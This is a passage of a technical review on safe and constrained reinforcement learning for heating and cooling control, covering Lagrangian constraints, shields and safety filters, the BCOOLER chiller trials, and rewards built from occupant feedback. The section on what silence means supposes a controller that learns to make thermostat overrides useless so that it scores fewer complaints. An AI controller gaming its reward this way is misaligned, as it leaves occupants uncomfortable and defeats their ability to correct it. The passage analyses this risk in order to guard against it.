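J_r is the expected sum of discounted rewards, here minus the energy used. J_c is the expected discounted sum of comfort violations, and d is the amount of violation the engineer will allow. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. To solve it, they combine the two parts into

L = J_r − λ (J_c − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a penalty weight. Training repeats three steps:

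1. Improve the policy for a while, with λ held at its current value.
2. Estimate the violations J_c under the new policy.
3. Add η (J_c − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and keep the result between zero and a chosen maximum.

If violations come to 5 degree-hours a day against a budget of 2, and η is 0.001, λ rises by 0.003. In the example room from the previous section, each degree-hour below the comfort band saves €0.02. When λ starts at 0, the agent leaves the heating off, so violations exceed the budget and λ rises. Once λ passes €0.02, the agent holds the room at the edge of the band, violations stop and λ falls again. It then hovers around €0.02, which economists call the shadow price of the limit, the cost of tightening it by one unit. The engineer therefore sets a budget in degree-hours instead of a price.

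If training succeeds, the constraint is guaranteed to hold only on average. Without discounting, a budget of 2 degree-hours a day permits 29 comfortable days followed by one day with 60 degree-hours. The average is also taken over the training conditions, so it gives little assurance about weather or faults that the simulator never produced.

Setting the budget to zero to rule out the bad day turns the constraint into a fixed penalty when some violation is unavoidable. Liebeskind and colleagues set a zero budget for their simulated house, where no controller could avoid every violation. The multiplier could only rise, and it reached its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs. The penalty was therefore a number the researchers had chosen when they capped the multiplier, and the resulting controllers still violated the comfort band.

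### Blocking and correcting actions

Other methods check each action before it reaches the equipment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a program called a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

Working out which actions are safe requires a model of the building. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The engineer first marks the forbidden states, such as those with any room below 18 °C. A computer then marks every state from which bad enough weather could force the building into a marked state, whatever the controller did. It repeats this step until it finds no more. In each remaining state, at least one action keeps the building out of the marked states, and the shield permits all such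 actions.

This guarantee is much stronger than one that holds only on average, because it covers every step, including those during training, provided that the model includes everything the weather and occupants can do. The computation gets harder as the state includes more quantities, so a shield for one room is far easier to build than one for the 126 zones of the Mountain View office.

Projection changes an unsafe action as little as possible. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated commercial buildings. Every five minutes, a heat balance fitted to recent readings predicts each zone's next temperature from its airflow and the heat from its coil. The combinations that keep the zone in its comfort band form a polygon on a graph of airflow against heat. Projection leaves the agent's choice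 unchanged if it lies inside the polygon and otherwise moves it to the nearest point of the polygon.

Suppose a zone needs 1,000 W from its coil to stay at 21 °C and the agent proposes 600 W. If more airflow would not help, projection raises the heat to exactly 1,000 W. The guarantee covers only the temperature predicted one step ahead, so it is only as reliable as the heat balance used for the prediction. On a cold morning, there may be no combination of airflow and heat that brings the zone into its comfort band within five minutes, in which case Chen and colleagues leave the agent's choice unchanged.

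A one-step check can also be too short. In a house with underfloor heating, switching the heat off at four in the morning barely changes the temperature in the next five minutes, but it may leave too little time to warm the rooms by seven. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends the check further ahead. The agent proposes an action, and the filter searches for a plan that starts with it, stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. If no such plan exists, the filter substitutes an action that has one. The probability of staying safe depends on the model's accuracy.

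A predictive filter needs a model and a forecast, which is most of what MPC needs, so an engineer who has both might reasonably doubt that the building needs a learned policy. One reason to use one is that the filter's model only has to be good enough to rule out dangerous actions, while the policy can learn finer ways to save energy from data.

Filters can also hide a bad policy. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that the usual tests count violations only after the filter has corrected the actions, so a policy that proposes something dangerous at every step can look as safe as one that never does. The difference matters when a technician bypasses the filter or a renovation makes the filter's model wrong. The paper proposes counting violations both before and after correction, and also testing with the filter off.

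Another option is to check the policy once, after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) bounds how sharply a trained network's output can change with its inputs, then uses that bound to help prove that if a simulated home starts within its temperature limits, it will stay there. The controller then needs no filter at run time, but the proof too is only as reliable as the model of the home.

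### BCOOLER

The main field test of the constrained approach used BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google developed with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two chiller plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run, and the plant's existing controllers applied them.

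BCOOLER's reward was minus the energy that the plant used in each five-minute interval, with no comfort term. The managers' other requirements became 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits a setting, for example by capping a chiller's temperature setpoint at 42 °F (5.6 °C). BCOOLER could always respect these constraints by not proposing forbidden settings. An observation constraint limits a sensor reading, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) over the coming minutes, so respecting it requires predicting how an action will affect that reading.

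For these predictions, the team trained ten neural networks on records from the plant, since it had no accurate simulator. Given 50 sensor readings and a possible action, each network predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. The team retrained the networks every day. BCOOLER then chose each action as follows:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action constraints. Without those constraints, even a coarse grid would have contained about 10 million.
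2. The ten networks predicted the consequences of every candidate.
3. BCOOLER took the average prediction for each constrained reading, moved it one standard deviation towards the limit, and discarded the candidate if the result broke the limit.
4. From the remaining candidates, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a standard deviation to that prediction too. In 5% of steps, it explored by favouring actions that looked promising but uncertain.

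The third step makes the filter pessimistic. With a limit of 45 °F, a candidate with an average prediction of 44.5 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, because the sum is 44.8 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.8 °F, the sum is 45.3 °F and BCOOLER discards the candidate. The ten predictions tend to differ most for actions that have rarely been tried at the plant, so those actions usually get the largest safety margin.

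The margin gives no protection when all ten networks make the same mistake, as they did in early versions. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict its data well from the sensor readings alone, and their predictions often did not depend on the proposed action. A filter using these predictions cannot tell a safe action from a dangerous one. The team discovered the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. It fixed this by choosing the inputs by hand and training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

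When no candidate passed the filter, BCOOLER returned control of the plant to Trane's rule-based controller. It also did so if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if either company's staff were uneasy about its recommendations. Trane's operators had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

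This design was unsuited to one equipment limit because its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. To prevent wear, a chiller could not be switched on or off more than once every two hours. The team therefore wrote rules to choose the number of chillers and used the learned part of the controller to choose the other settings. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* replaces such rules with several learning agents that act on different timescales, but only in simulation.

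### Why the team rejected fixed penalties

Luo and colleagues considered penalties, which would have matched the managers' wishes better than absolute limits because the managers would tolerate small, occasional violations of the observation constraints. But the team found it very hard to get anyone to specify penalty values. They also could not strictly guarantee that the limits would hold, because future readings depend partly on the weather and on demand. They compromised by respecting every limit as long as the predictions were right and adjusting the system by hand when they were not.

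The number of limits was another reason to avoid penalties. The most common kind of learning agent uses a single network to output an action directly. Training one to respect dozens of interacting limits would have required balancing their penalties against one another and against energy use. BCOOLER searched through candidate actions instead, so it could apply each limit in its own units, as a temperature or a flow.

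In the trials, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The team excluded data from the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the site with the 9% saving as the campus and the other as the commercial building.

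This is a better comparison than most in the field, because both controllers ran the same real plant in similar weather. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, and the trials took place between seasons, so savings over a full year could differ. Most of the researchers worked for the companies that built the system.

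The evidence on comfort is thinner. Luo and colleagues report that comfort stayed the same because BCOOLER respected the managers' constraints. In the trial whose record they show, it did so most of the time, about as often as the old controller. That supports the claim only if the constraints captured what the occupants needed. The team also had no time to test alternative designs on the live plants, so the trials show that a constrained controller can save energy, but not that well-chosen penalties would have done worse.

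### Writing the limits down

A constraint can be misspecified just as a reward can. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but neither they nor the engineers could list all the rules in advance. The managers had never needed to write them as formulas. Some were complicated. For example, one temperature limit followed a sloping line between two points, stayed between an upper and a lower level, allowed a margin of 3 and then had a separate cap. Several of its numbers came from sensors or from settings the manager could change.

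Rules that are each sensible can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires three pumps whenever two chillers run, another requires at least 60 litres a second through each pump, and a third caps total flow at 150 litres a second. With two chillers running, no action satisfies all three. BCOOLER's constraints conflicted in this way, so in some five-minute steps the search found no permitted action. The team had to find which constraints conflicted and work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

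Other limits were too strict without being contradictory. When the team compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's, it found several cases in which the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them at times. The team and Trane relaxed these constraints. That was probably right, since the managers had long accepted the old controller's behaviour, but the same procedure could also permit poor actions that the old controller took routinely.

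These checks are good at finding limits that are too strict, because such limits make the search fail or the two controllers disagree, but a missing limit is harder to notice. BCOOLER's reward contained only energy, so it did not protect requirements that everyone had forgotten to list. The remaining protection came from the building's own safety checks and the people watching. An observation constraint applies to a sensor reading, so it is also only as reliable as the sensor. BCOOLER learned to adjust its setpoints for some sensors that had drifted.

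*Development of the Reward Function to support Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Landry, McArthur and colleagues, 2022) also turns operators' knowledge into a specification, in this case for an agent being prepared to run a heat recovery chiller at a 6,000 m² university laboratory. The chiller cools one part of the building and uses the extracted heat in another. Some of the operators' advice became firm limits. The agent had to keep the chilled side between 4.4 and 8.9 °C and the hot side between 48.9 and 60 °C, and could move each setpoint by only 0.56 °C at a time.

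The operators also warned that the machine sometimes dropped from two running compressors to none, which could wear it out early. The researchers could not turn this into a limit on a setpoint, so they specified a "very large negative reward" without giving a figure. Their published formula is

R = ε ρ S + (S − S_previous)

S is the current cost saving, ε is a small weight, and ρ is 0 when no compressor is running and 1 otherwise. The formula has no separate term for switching. When the compressors stop, the second part falls by the lost saving, but it rises by the same amount when they restart. Apart from discounting, the agent loses only the savings it would have made in between, with no penalty for wear. Supporters of constraints could cite this as a case where a reward failed to capture an operator's clear instruction. A direct rule against restarting too soon would have been easier to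 check.

Supporters of weighted rewards reasonably reply that every constraint also has a price. In the previous section's corner room, one degree of warmth costs €0.04 an hour with the heat pump, or €0.12 if the heat pump cannot keep up and an electric heater takes over. A controller with a strict limit of 21 °C incurs either cost, even for a meeting room that the schedule wrongly lists as occupied. Chen and colleagues use the shadow price to state the general rule that if meeting a requirement exactly costs more than it is worth to the owner, a penalty set at the owner's valuation is the better objective.

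The case for constraints is strongest for requirements that are worth far more than they cost to meet, such as fresh air or the minimum flow through a chiller. Building codes and manufacturers' manuals often already specify such limits. The case is weaker for a comfort band, because most owners would accept a temperature a tenth of a degree outside it if the saving were large enough.

Nobody knows how much work a good list of constraints usually takes. Luo and colleagues say the process was time-consuming and needed close collaboration with HVAC experts. Of the 104 field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, only 13 report the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discuss the problems involved.

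### Later deployments

BCOOLER's trials were two temporary experiments. Some later systems have kept its arrangement, in which a learning agent recommends setpoints and conventional controllers carry them out. Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling, describes using reinforcement learning this way at Merck's site in West Point, Pennsylvania. Phaidra chose the site because several years of investment had already made the plant stable and efficient. The account is the vendor's own, and such a plant is an easy place to stay within limits, though a demanding test of savings.

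Other developers have tried to learn about a building's problems before training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe where learning agents took over the HVAC system in 2020. The system used more than 800 sensors and controlled about 100 variables. The developers interviewed the facility managers about trouble spots and built a digital twin calibrated to the building's energy data. Interviews like these can reveal requirements that no sensor records, although the first list of requirements will probably still need correcting, as it did with BCOOLER.

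Even a short list of limits can be hard to interpret. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learning agent with a rule-based controller for the chillers at an Australian university. Each chiller has a minimum part-load ratio, the lowest share of its capacity at which it should run. The agent went below this limit more often than the rule-based controller, but only briefly and when the campus needed little cooling. The study nevertheless reports "superior constraint adherence" for the agent, based on several measures combined. If running briefly below the minimum is harmless, the limit was too strict, but if it damages the chiller, better results on other measures do not make up for it.

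Data centres have clearer limits, since operators know what temperatures their servers can tolerate. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 deployment in a working data centre, where an agent trained on past records cut energy use by 14 to 21%. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

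Homes are harder, because the acceptable temperature depends on who lives there. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of a learning controller in an occupied house in Indiana. After correction for the weather, the heat pump used about 21% less energy than with a constant setpoint. But the controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

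## The case for letting occupants define comfort

According to Mulayim and colleagues, the occupants of the Indiana house asked for 18 °C for six hours a day and 20 °C for the rest. Two of their three discomfort reports came when the room was at 18 °C during those six hours. A comfort band around the requested temperatures would have shown no violation either time.

Some engineers conclude that a fixed comfort band is itself a misspecified reward, however carefully the designer weights or enforces it. People prefer different temperatures, and the same person may want a warmer room when tired or ill. The predicted mean vote (PMV) doesn't capture these differences, because it estimates the average rating of a large group. *Enhancing HVAC energy management through multi-zone occupant-centric approach* (Liu, Wu and Wu, 2024) adds that static models of occupants miss changes in behaviour within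 a day.

A fixed comfort band can also make a controller look better than it is. Electricity companies sometimes want homes to heat less at times of peak demand, but occupants can turn the thermostat back up. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, which uses data from 701 Quebec households, warns that researchers may overestimate how much these homes can reduce demand if they assume that people stay comfortable throughout a prescribed range.

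### Turning occupants' signals into rewards

The easiest signal to collect is a thermostat override, when an occupant changes the setpoint that the controller chose. In 2020, June Young Park and Zoltan Nagy presented HVACLearn, an early reinforcement learning controller that used overrides, and tested it in a simulated office. Gunay had already field-tested related adaptive controllers for over a year in a shared office and in private ones, and found that they could cut heating, cooling and lighting loads without making occupants less comfortable.

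A newer field trial took place in an occupied academic building in Ottawa. *Comfort speaks in more than one way*, a summary by BrainBox AI, which sells building-control software, describes the method as a multi-armed bandit. Such a program records how well each option has worked, usually picks the best one and sometimes tries another. Here the options were temperature settings. A setting "wins" if energy use falls and nobody touches the thermostat, and "loses" if somebody overrides it. The system saved up to 12.7% of energy in one zone, where people were happy with a slightly cooler winter, and kept another zone warmer because its occupants preferred that. The 12.7% figure is the best result from a single zone, so it is a poor guide to the whole building. The company's founder co-authored the underlying paper, published in 2026.

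A comfort vote is more direct, because occupants say how they feel. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) collected comfort ratings from workers in a 322 m² Yokohama office used by about 19 people. A generative AI model used these ratings and sensor readings to propose setpoints, which the workers could then enter at the thermostats. They report up to 48% less energy use and up to 26% better comfort than under normal operation. The system had no reinforcement learning agent, so the study shows that votes can guide the control of a real office but not that an agent can learn from them.

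Personal comfort models predict how one person would respond to given conditions. An agent can train on these predictions, which reduces the need to keep asking the occupant. In *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction*, Lee, He and colleagues (2021) trained an agent this way for a simulated private office. Their model gives the probability that the occupant feels cold, comfortable or hot at each air temperature.

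*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) adds data from wearable sensors and learns a separate policy for each occupant. But its agents act in a simplified simulation, and their comfort score is a prediction from the comfort models. If a model wrongly predicts that someone likes 26 °C, an agent that keeps the room at 26 °C gets an excellent score. This method removes the designer's band, but a prediction error can misspecify the reward in the same way.

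### Asking whether today was better than yesterday

Many people would struggle to score a room from 1 to 100 but can easily say which of two days was more comfortable. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use one such comparison a day to tune a controller. They assume that each day has a hidden utility J for the occupant, and that

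probability of preferring today = 1 / (1 + e^−(J_today − J_yesterday))

If the days are equally good, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if today is better by 1 and to 95% if it is better by 3, so the formula allows for inconsistent answers when the difference is small.

For the next day, the algorithm chooses the lower limit on daytime temperature and the heating price above which that limit drops to 20 °C. It keeps every candidate utility function that explains the answers almost as well as the best one, and picks the settings that could bring the largest improvement under any of these functions. It also accounts for the outdoor temperature, since otherwise it might mistake the effect of a mild day for an effect of the settings.

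Over two simulated months, this raised utility by up to 23% compared with the standard controller. The controller used MPC, but the same tuning could set a learned controller's reward weights. The simulated occupants were unusual. One cared only about cost, and the other only about comfort. Part of the second occupant's discomfort formula sets the ideal indoor temperature 20 °C above the outdoor average, so the ideal is 15 °C on a day that averages −5 °C. Being one degree away from that ideal adds 100 points of discomfort, as many as the PMV-based part of the formula adds when it predicts that everyone will be dissatisfied. The 23% is therefore weak evidence about real people, even if the algorithm could learn more ordinary preferences equally well.

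*Human-in-the-loop* (2025) uses better-or-worse answers to adjust a simulated room continuously, and learns faster when the answers contain no noise.

### A simulated person who complains

Korkusuz (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, turns thermostat complaints into the whole reward, with no energy term. The agent controls a simulated room in Amsterdam with one occupant. Each 15-minute step works as follows:

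1. The agent receives the outdoor temperature and the room's air temperature, radiant temperature and humidity. It chooses a heating setpoint between 18 and 36 °C, and the cooling setpoint is always half a degree higher.
2. EnergyPlus simulates the room.
3. The simulated person's PMV, which the agent never sees, determines the probability of a complaint.
4. The program decides at random, with that probability, whether the person complains. A complaint gives a reward of −1, and silence gives 0.

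The probability of a complaint is

P = k (e^(s₁ × PMV − c₁) + e^(−s₂ × PMV − c₂)), up to a maximum of 1

The first exponential grows as the person gets hot and the second as the person gets cold. The s values set how quickly complaints increase, the c values shift the two curves, and k is the person's general willingness to complain. Someone who minds cold more than heat would have different values on the two sides, but Korkusuz tested only people with the same values on both.

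With the thesis's values (k = 0.1, both s = 1 and both c = 2), a perfectly comfortable person complains in 2.7% of steps, or about 2.6 times a day. At a PMV of 0.6, slightly too warm by the usual standard, the same person complains about 3.1 times a day. The agent has to detect this difference of half a complaint a day, but the daily count varies by about 1.6 through chance alone. Telling the two conditions apart with reasonable confidence would take about three months in each.

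The reward as written is correct, since complaints are rarest at a PMV of 0, which is about 20 to 22 °C for this warmly dressed person. Yet after a simulated year of training, the policy settled near 25 °C. When Korkusuz changed the formula so that a perfectly comfortable person never complained, it settled near 28 °C. An untrained policy starts at roughly 27 °C, the middle of the permitted range, so the agent had probably not finished learning in either case.

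The agent gets the same reward of −1 whether the person is too hot or too cold, but someone who turns a real thermostat up by two degrees shows that they are too cold and roughly by how much. A reward or comfort model that used this information would need fewer complaints to learn.

### Too few votes

Real people give much less feedback than this simulated person. The Indiana household made three reports in 30 days, during which a controller acting every five minutes would make 8,640 decisions. Simulations have long assumed occupants who are more responsive than real ones. In a 2014 study by Fazenda and colleagues, the simulated tenant responded to discomfort immediately, which *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) concedes "might seem unrealistic".

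The usual reply is to start from what is known about people in general and let each vote adjust it. The Bayesian comfort model that Auffenberg, Snow and colleagues, in *A comfort-based approach to smart heating and air conditioning*, propose learns from one user's feedback. A simple version shows how such a model can work. Suppose people's ideal temperatures average 22 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and a single vote reveals someone's ideal with a typical error of 3 °C. Bayes' rule then gives the starting assumption, called the prior, as much weight as four votes. If a person's votes average 25 °C, the estimate moves as follows:

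| Votes so far | Estimated ideal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 °C |
| 1 | 22.6 °C |
| 4 | 23.5 °C |
| 16 | 24.4 °C |

The prior keeps one odd vote from overheating the room and gives the controller a sensible target on the first day. But at three votes a month, collecting 16 votes takes more than five months, by which time the season and the person's clothes have changed. For someone who never votes, the estimate stays at the population average, which is the assumption this approach was meant to replace.

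### What silence means

If a controller relies on counting overrides, it can't distinguish between occupants who are comfortable, those who are out, and those who have given up on adjusting the thermostat. An occupancy sensor can detect an empty room, but occupants who have given up are harder to identify because, like comfortable occupants, they are present and leave the thermostat alone.

Overrides are ambiguous too. Alan, Shann and colleagues gave 30 UK households smart thermostats that responded to real-time electricity prices. Over a month, the households formed different ideas of what the thermostat was doing and used it differently. Someone who turns the heating down may be too warm or may have noticed that electricity is expensive.

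A reward for few overrides creates a more serious problem, because the controller can also increase its reward by making overrides difficult or useless. For example, it could return to its own setpoint ten minutes after every change until the occupant stopped trying. The controller doesn't need to plan ahead for this kind of problem to occur. Suppose a cold setting prompts five overrides in its first ten days, and then the occupant gives up and wears a coat. After 100 days, the bandit has recorded 95 days without an override for this setting. A comfortable setting that somebody changes once every ten days has only 90, and it uses more energy.

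Neither Korkusuz nor BrainBox AI reports a controller that learned to suppress overrides. The Delft simulation could not have revealed one, because its simulated person remains equally willing to complain no matter how often complaining fails. A long field trial could reveal one if the researchers also asked occupants who did not complain how they felt.

Some evidence suggests that a building can discourage people from using a control while leaving them uncomfortable. *Nudging and usage of thermal comfort-related systems* (2021) describes a laboratory test with 36 people and a desk fan. Feedback messages led people in a warm room to use the fan less and put up with the discomfort, and some wanted to be cooler than before. Researchers, not a controller, designed the messages, but a controller that counted fan use as discomfort would have scored them as a success.

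The best protection is probably to give the agent no control over the override. A fixed rule could hold each change for several hours, for example, and the agent would have no action that shortened this period. The owner could also ask a few randomly chosen occupants each week whether they are comfortable.

### Sharing a room

In a shared room, a reward based on complaints gives the most influence to whoever complains most. Suppose ten people share an office. Nine are happiest at 22 °C, and each complains once a week for every degree away from it. The tenth is happiest at 25 °C and complains ten times a week for every degree away from that. At 22 °C, the tenth person makes 30 complaints a week. At 25 °C, the other nine make a total of 27, so the controller sets the room to 25 °C.

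If the system knows each person's ideal temperature, it can combine them in other ways:

| What the rule minimises | Temperature chosen |
|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 25 °C |
| Total distance from everyone's ideal | 22 °C |
| Total squared distance | 22.3 °C |
| Distance for the worst-off person | 23.5 °C |

Each rule reflects a view of fairness, so somebody still has to choose the objective even when the controller learns from occupants. The rules also give people different reasons to exaggerate. Under the last rule, the tenth person could claim an ideal of 28 °C and get exactly 25 °C. Minimising the total distance selects the median. The tenth person's ideal is already above the median, so exaggerating it would not change the result, but this rule also does not account for how uncomfortable that person is.

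All the rules except the first require identifying which occupant gave the feedback. An app can identify its users, but a wall thermostat usually can't. Korkusuz expects that simulating more people would make the reward steadier and more informative, and leaves fairness between them to future work.

*Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings* uses about 19 months of dissatisfaction reports from a large open-plan office. It fits a statistical model to the reports and room conditions, and looks for the best thermostat settings both with and without allowing for changes in preferences over time. Only people unhappy enough to file a report are represented, so the method still depends on assumptions about everyone else.

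Sometimes no single temperature suits everyone, and a personal fan, a heater or a different desk may work better. In a preliminary test, Sawada and colleagues described four imaginary rooms to the language model GPT-4, with a target of 22 °C and a worker in the 19 °C room who rated their comfort at 5 out of 10. The model advised the worker to move to the 25 °C room, which was also 3 °C from the target.

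## Do learned controllers breach comfort in real buildings, and is the reward the cause?

Learned controllers sometimes let rooms in real buildings get too warm or too cold. In the field trials with a detailed comfort record, most of these breaches were small, and the written reward clearly explains only a few of them. In other cases the equipment was already running near full capacity, or the agent did something that its reward penalised.

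The weights on energy and comfort in a published reward are often enough to determine whether the reward favoured a breach. If the comfort penalty for the breach was larger than any reward the agent could have gained by saving energy, the reward did not favour it, and the cause lies in the training or the simulator. The timing of the breach also matters, because an agent that is still learning in the building may do things that it later stops doing.

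### A Swiss office with too little cooling

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, tested an agent in a 23 m² office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, where one or two people usually worked. Cold water running through the ceiling cools the room, and every five minutes the agent chose how far to open the valve. It was an actor-critic agent, in which one neural network chooses the actions and a second estimates how much reward they will bring. The team trained it on a simple heat-balance simulator, then ran it in the office in July and August 2023. The reward was

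r = −θ (2.1 E + V²)

E is the cooling energy in kWh. V is the number of degrees by which the temperature is outside the 22 to 24 °C band, counted only during working hours, and θ scales the whole reward to keep training stable. The ceiling could deliver about 600 W of cooling at first, and about 750 W after the building's operators lowered the water temperature in July. The penalty for five minutes of full cooling was therefore at most 0.13, compared with 0.25 for five minutes at half a degree above the band.

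On three hot days in mid-August, the room stayed near 24 °C for much of the day and rose about half a degree above the comfort band towards evening, when the valve was almost fully open. Silvestri and colleagues attribute this to the weather and the ceiling's limited power, and their simulations support that explanation.

Before the field trial, the researchers tested several controllers in a simulated summer. One was an idealised MPC controller with a perfect model and perfect forecasts, which maximised the same reward as the agent. It still had about 95% as many comfort violations as the agent, so better learning would have done little for comfort. Better learning could have saved much energy, though, since the ideal controller used far less. A conventional controller that aimed for 23 °C, the middle of the comfort band, had slightly more violations than the agent. These three controllers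 are very different but overheated the room by nearly the same amount, so the most likely cause is a shortage of cooling.

The agent might still have cooled the room further in the morning, so that the afternoon heat started from a lower temperature. Under its reward, this was worthwhile only if it expected a breach later, and it had too little reason to expect one because the simulator failed to reproduce the real office's sharp temperature peaks in the late afternoon. The team suspects that unmeasured heat from appliances and lights caused these peaks. The simulator's typical error on data not used to fit it was 0.59 °C, which is more than the breach itself. The simulation of the Madrid house was also weak, and the controller there also had no way left to cool when spring sunshine overheated rooms whose heating valves were already closed.

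Silvestri and colleagues report that the agent had 69% fewer violations than the best rule-based controller and used 9% less cooling before the change in water temperature. After the change, it had 68% fewer violations but used somewhat more cooling. However, the rule-based controller ran for only six days in June, and the weather correction is crude. It multiplies each day's violations by the average sunshine divided by that day's sunshine, so violations on a day with half the average sunshine count double. It does the same with outdoor temperature. The agent probably did improve comfort, since it also had 20 to 26% fewer violations than the rule-based controllers in simulation, but the size of the improvement in the real office is much less certain.

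### Warm water on a hot afternoon

FLEXLAB is a building test facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) set up one of its 60 m² cells as an office for six, with heated mannequins in place of people. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In the daytime it had only four actions. It could open the outdoor-air damper to 20% or 100% and set the chilled water to 6.7 or 10 °C.

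The reward for each 15-minute step was minus the energy used, in kWh. From 06:00 to 22:00 it also subtracted 2.5 for every degree the room was above 22.5 °C or below 21 °C.

The agent ran for nine days between August and October 2023, and a rule-based controller ran for 22 days. On mild days the agent opened the damper fully, cooled the room largely with outdoor air and kept it near its 22 °C setpoint. After a correction for outdoor temperature, the agent used 16.8% less energy than the rule-based controller. It also lowered the room's carbon dioxide level, although the reward did not include air quality.

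The agent did worse on hot days. On one of them, it kept the chilled water at 10 °C while the room grew too warm. An hour later, a separate safety program lowered the water temperature.

The written reward clearly favoured colder water, but the agent did not choose it. The plant usually used no more than 0.25 kWh in a step, so even switching it off entirely would have raised the reward by only about 0.25. A room just 0.1 °C above the limit lowered the reward by the same amount.

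Guo and colleagues offer three explanations but say they cannot be sure which is right. The training weather may not have included enough hot days. The simulator may rarely have produced the situation that arose, in which a warm room heats the air returning to the cooling coil, which worsens the cooling shortage. Or the agent may not have learned well, since they trained it on four selected days of weather and repeated training runs gave inconsistent results.

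A later simulation in the same paper gives some support to poor learning as the explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a deep Q-network and an actor-critic agent on the same reward, which now also included humidity. The actor-critic agent kept the room more comfortable and used less energy, so there was a better policy that the Q-network had not found. However, that Q-network had 48 actions to learn instead of four, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the one in the test cell. A more direct check would be to run the original policy in the simulator with the weather of that hot afternoon. The simulator was wrong if the simulated room stayed cool, but if it overheated too, the agent had failed to learn something it could have learned in the simulator.

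According to the paper, the hot-day result comes from two days with the agent and one with the rule-based controller. That is enough data to show that the agent could fail, but not enough to estimate how often it would.

### Three complaints in Indiana

The month-long Indiana trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* ran in January and February 2025. The agent's reward was in dollars:

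r = −(0.80 × peak + 0.15 × energy + 3 × deviation)

The peak is the highest hourly power over the next 24 hours, in kW, and the energy is in kWh. The deviation is the distance from the temperature the household requested, in degree-hours. There is no comfort band, so any deviation is penalized.

On one cold day, the agent set the thermostat to 19 °C during the daytime although the household had asked for 20 °C. Mulayim and colleagues think this happened because the objective put energy savings ahead of comfort in extreme cold. The published prices don't support that explanation. The heating used 79.4 kWh that day, which cost about $12 at the reward's price, while the penalty for sixteen hours at one degree below the request was $48. Even turning the heating off would have saved only the $12 and the peak charge. To offset the other $36 of the penalty, the peak would have had to fall by 45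 kW, far more than the heating in a house of this size draws.

The agent's design and training explain the cold day better. Every hour the agent plans the next 24 hours by minimising a simpler internal objective rather than by maximising the written reward directly. Training adjusts the weights in that objective so that the plans score better on the written reward. The internal objective squares the temperature deviation, which leaves the house a little below its target, as in the example room with a quadratic penalty. A linear penalty of $3 per degree-hour would not. The agent had also begun by imitating the old controller, and its internal weight on comfort rose during the trial. Unless the software used different prices from those in the paper, the cold day happened because the agent had failed to learn a reward that already penalised discomfort heavily.

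Early learning caused the first of the household's three complaints, which came on the second day, when the agent was still adjusting its weights and choosing low setpoints. The other two came while the room was at the 18 °C the household had requested. The reward was at fault for those, and more training would only have held the room closer to 18 °C.

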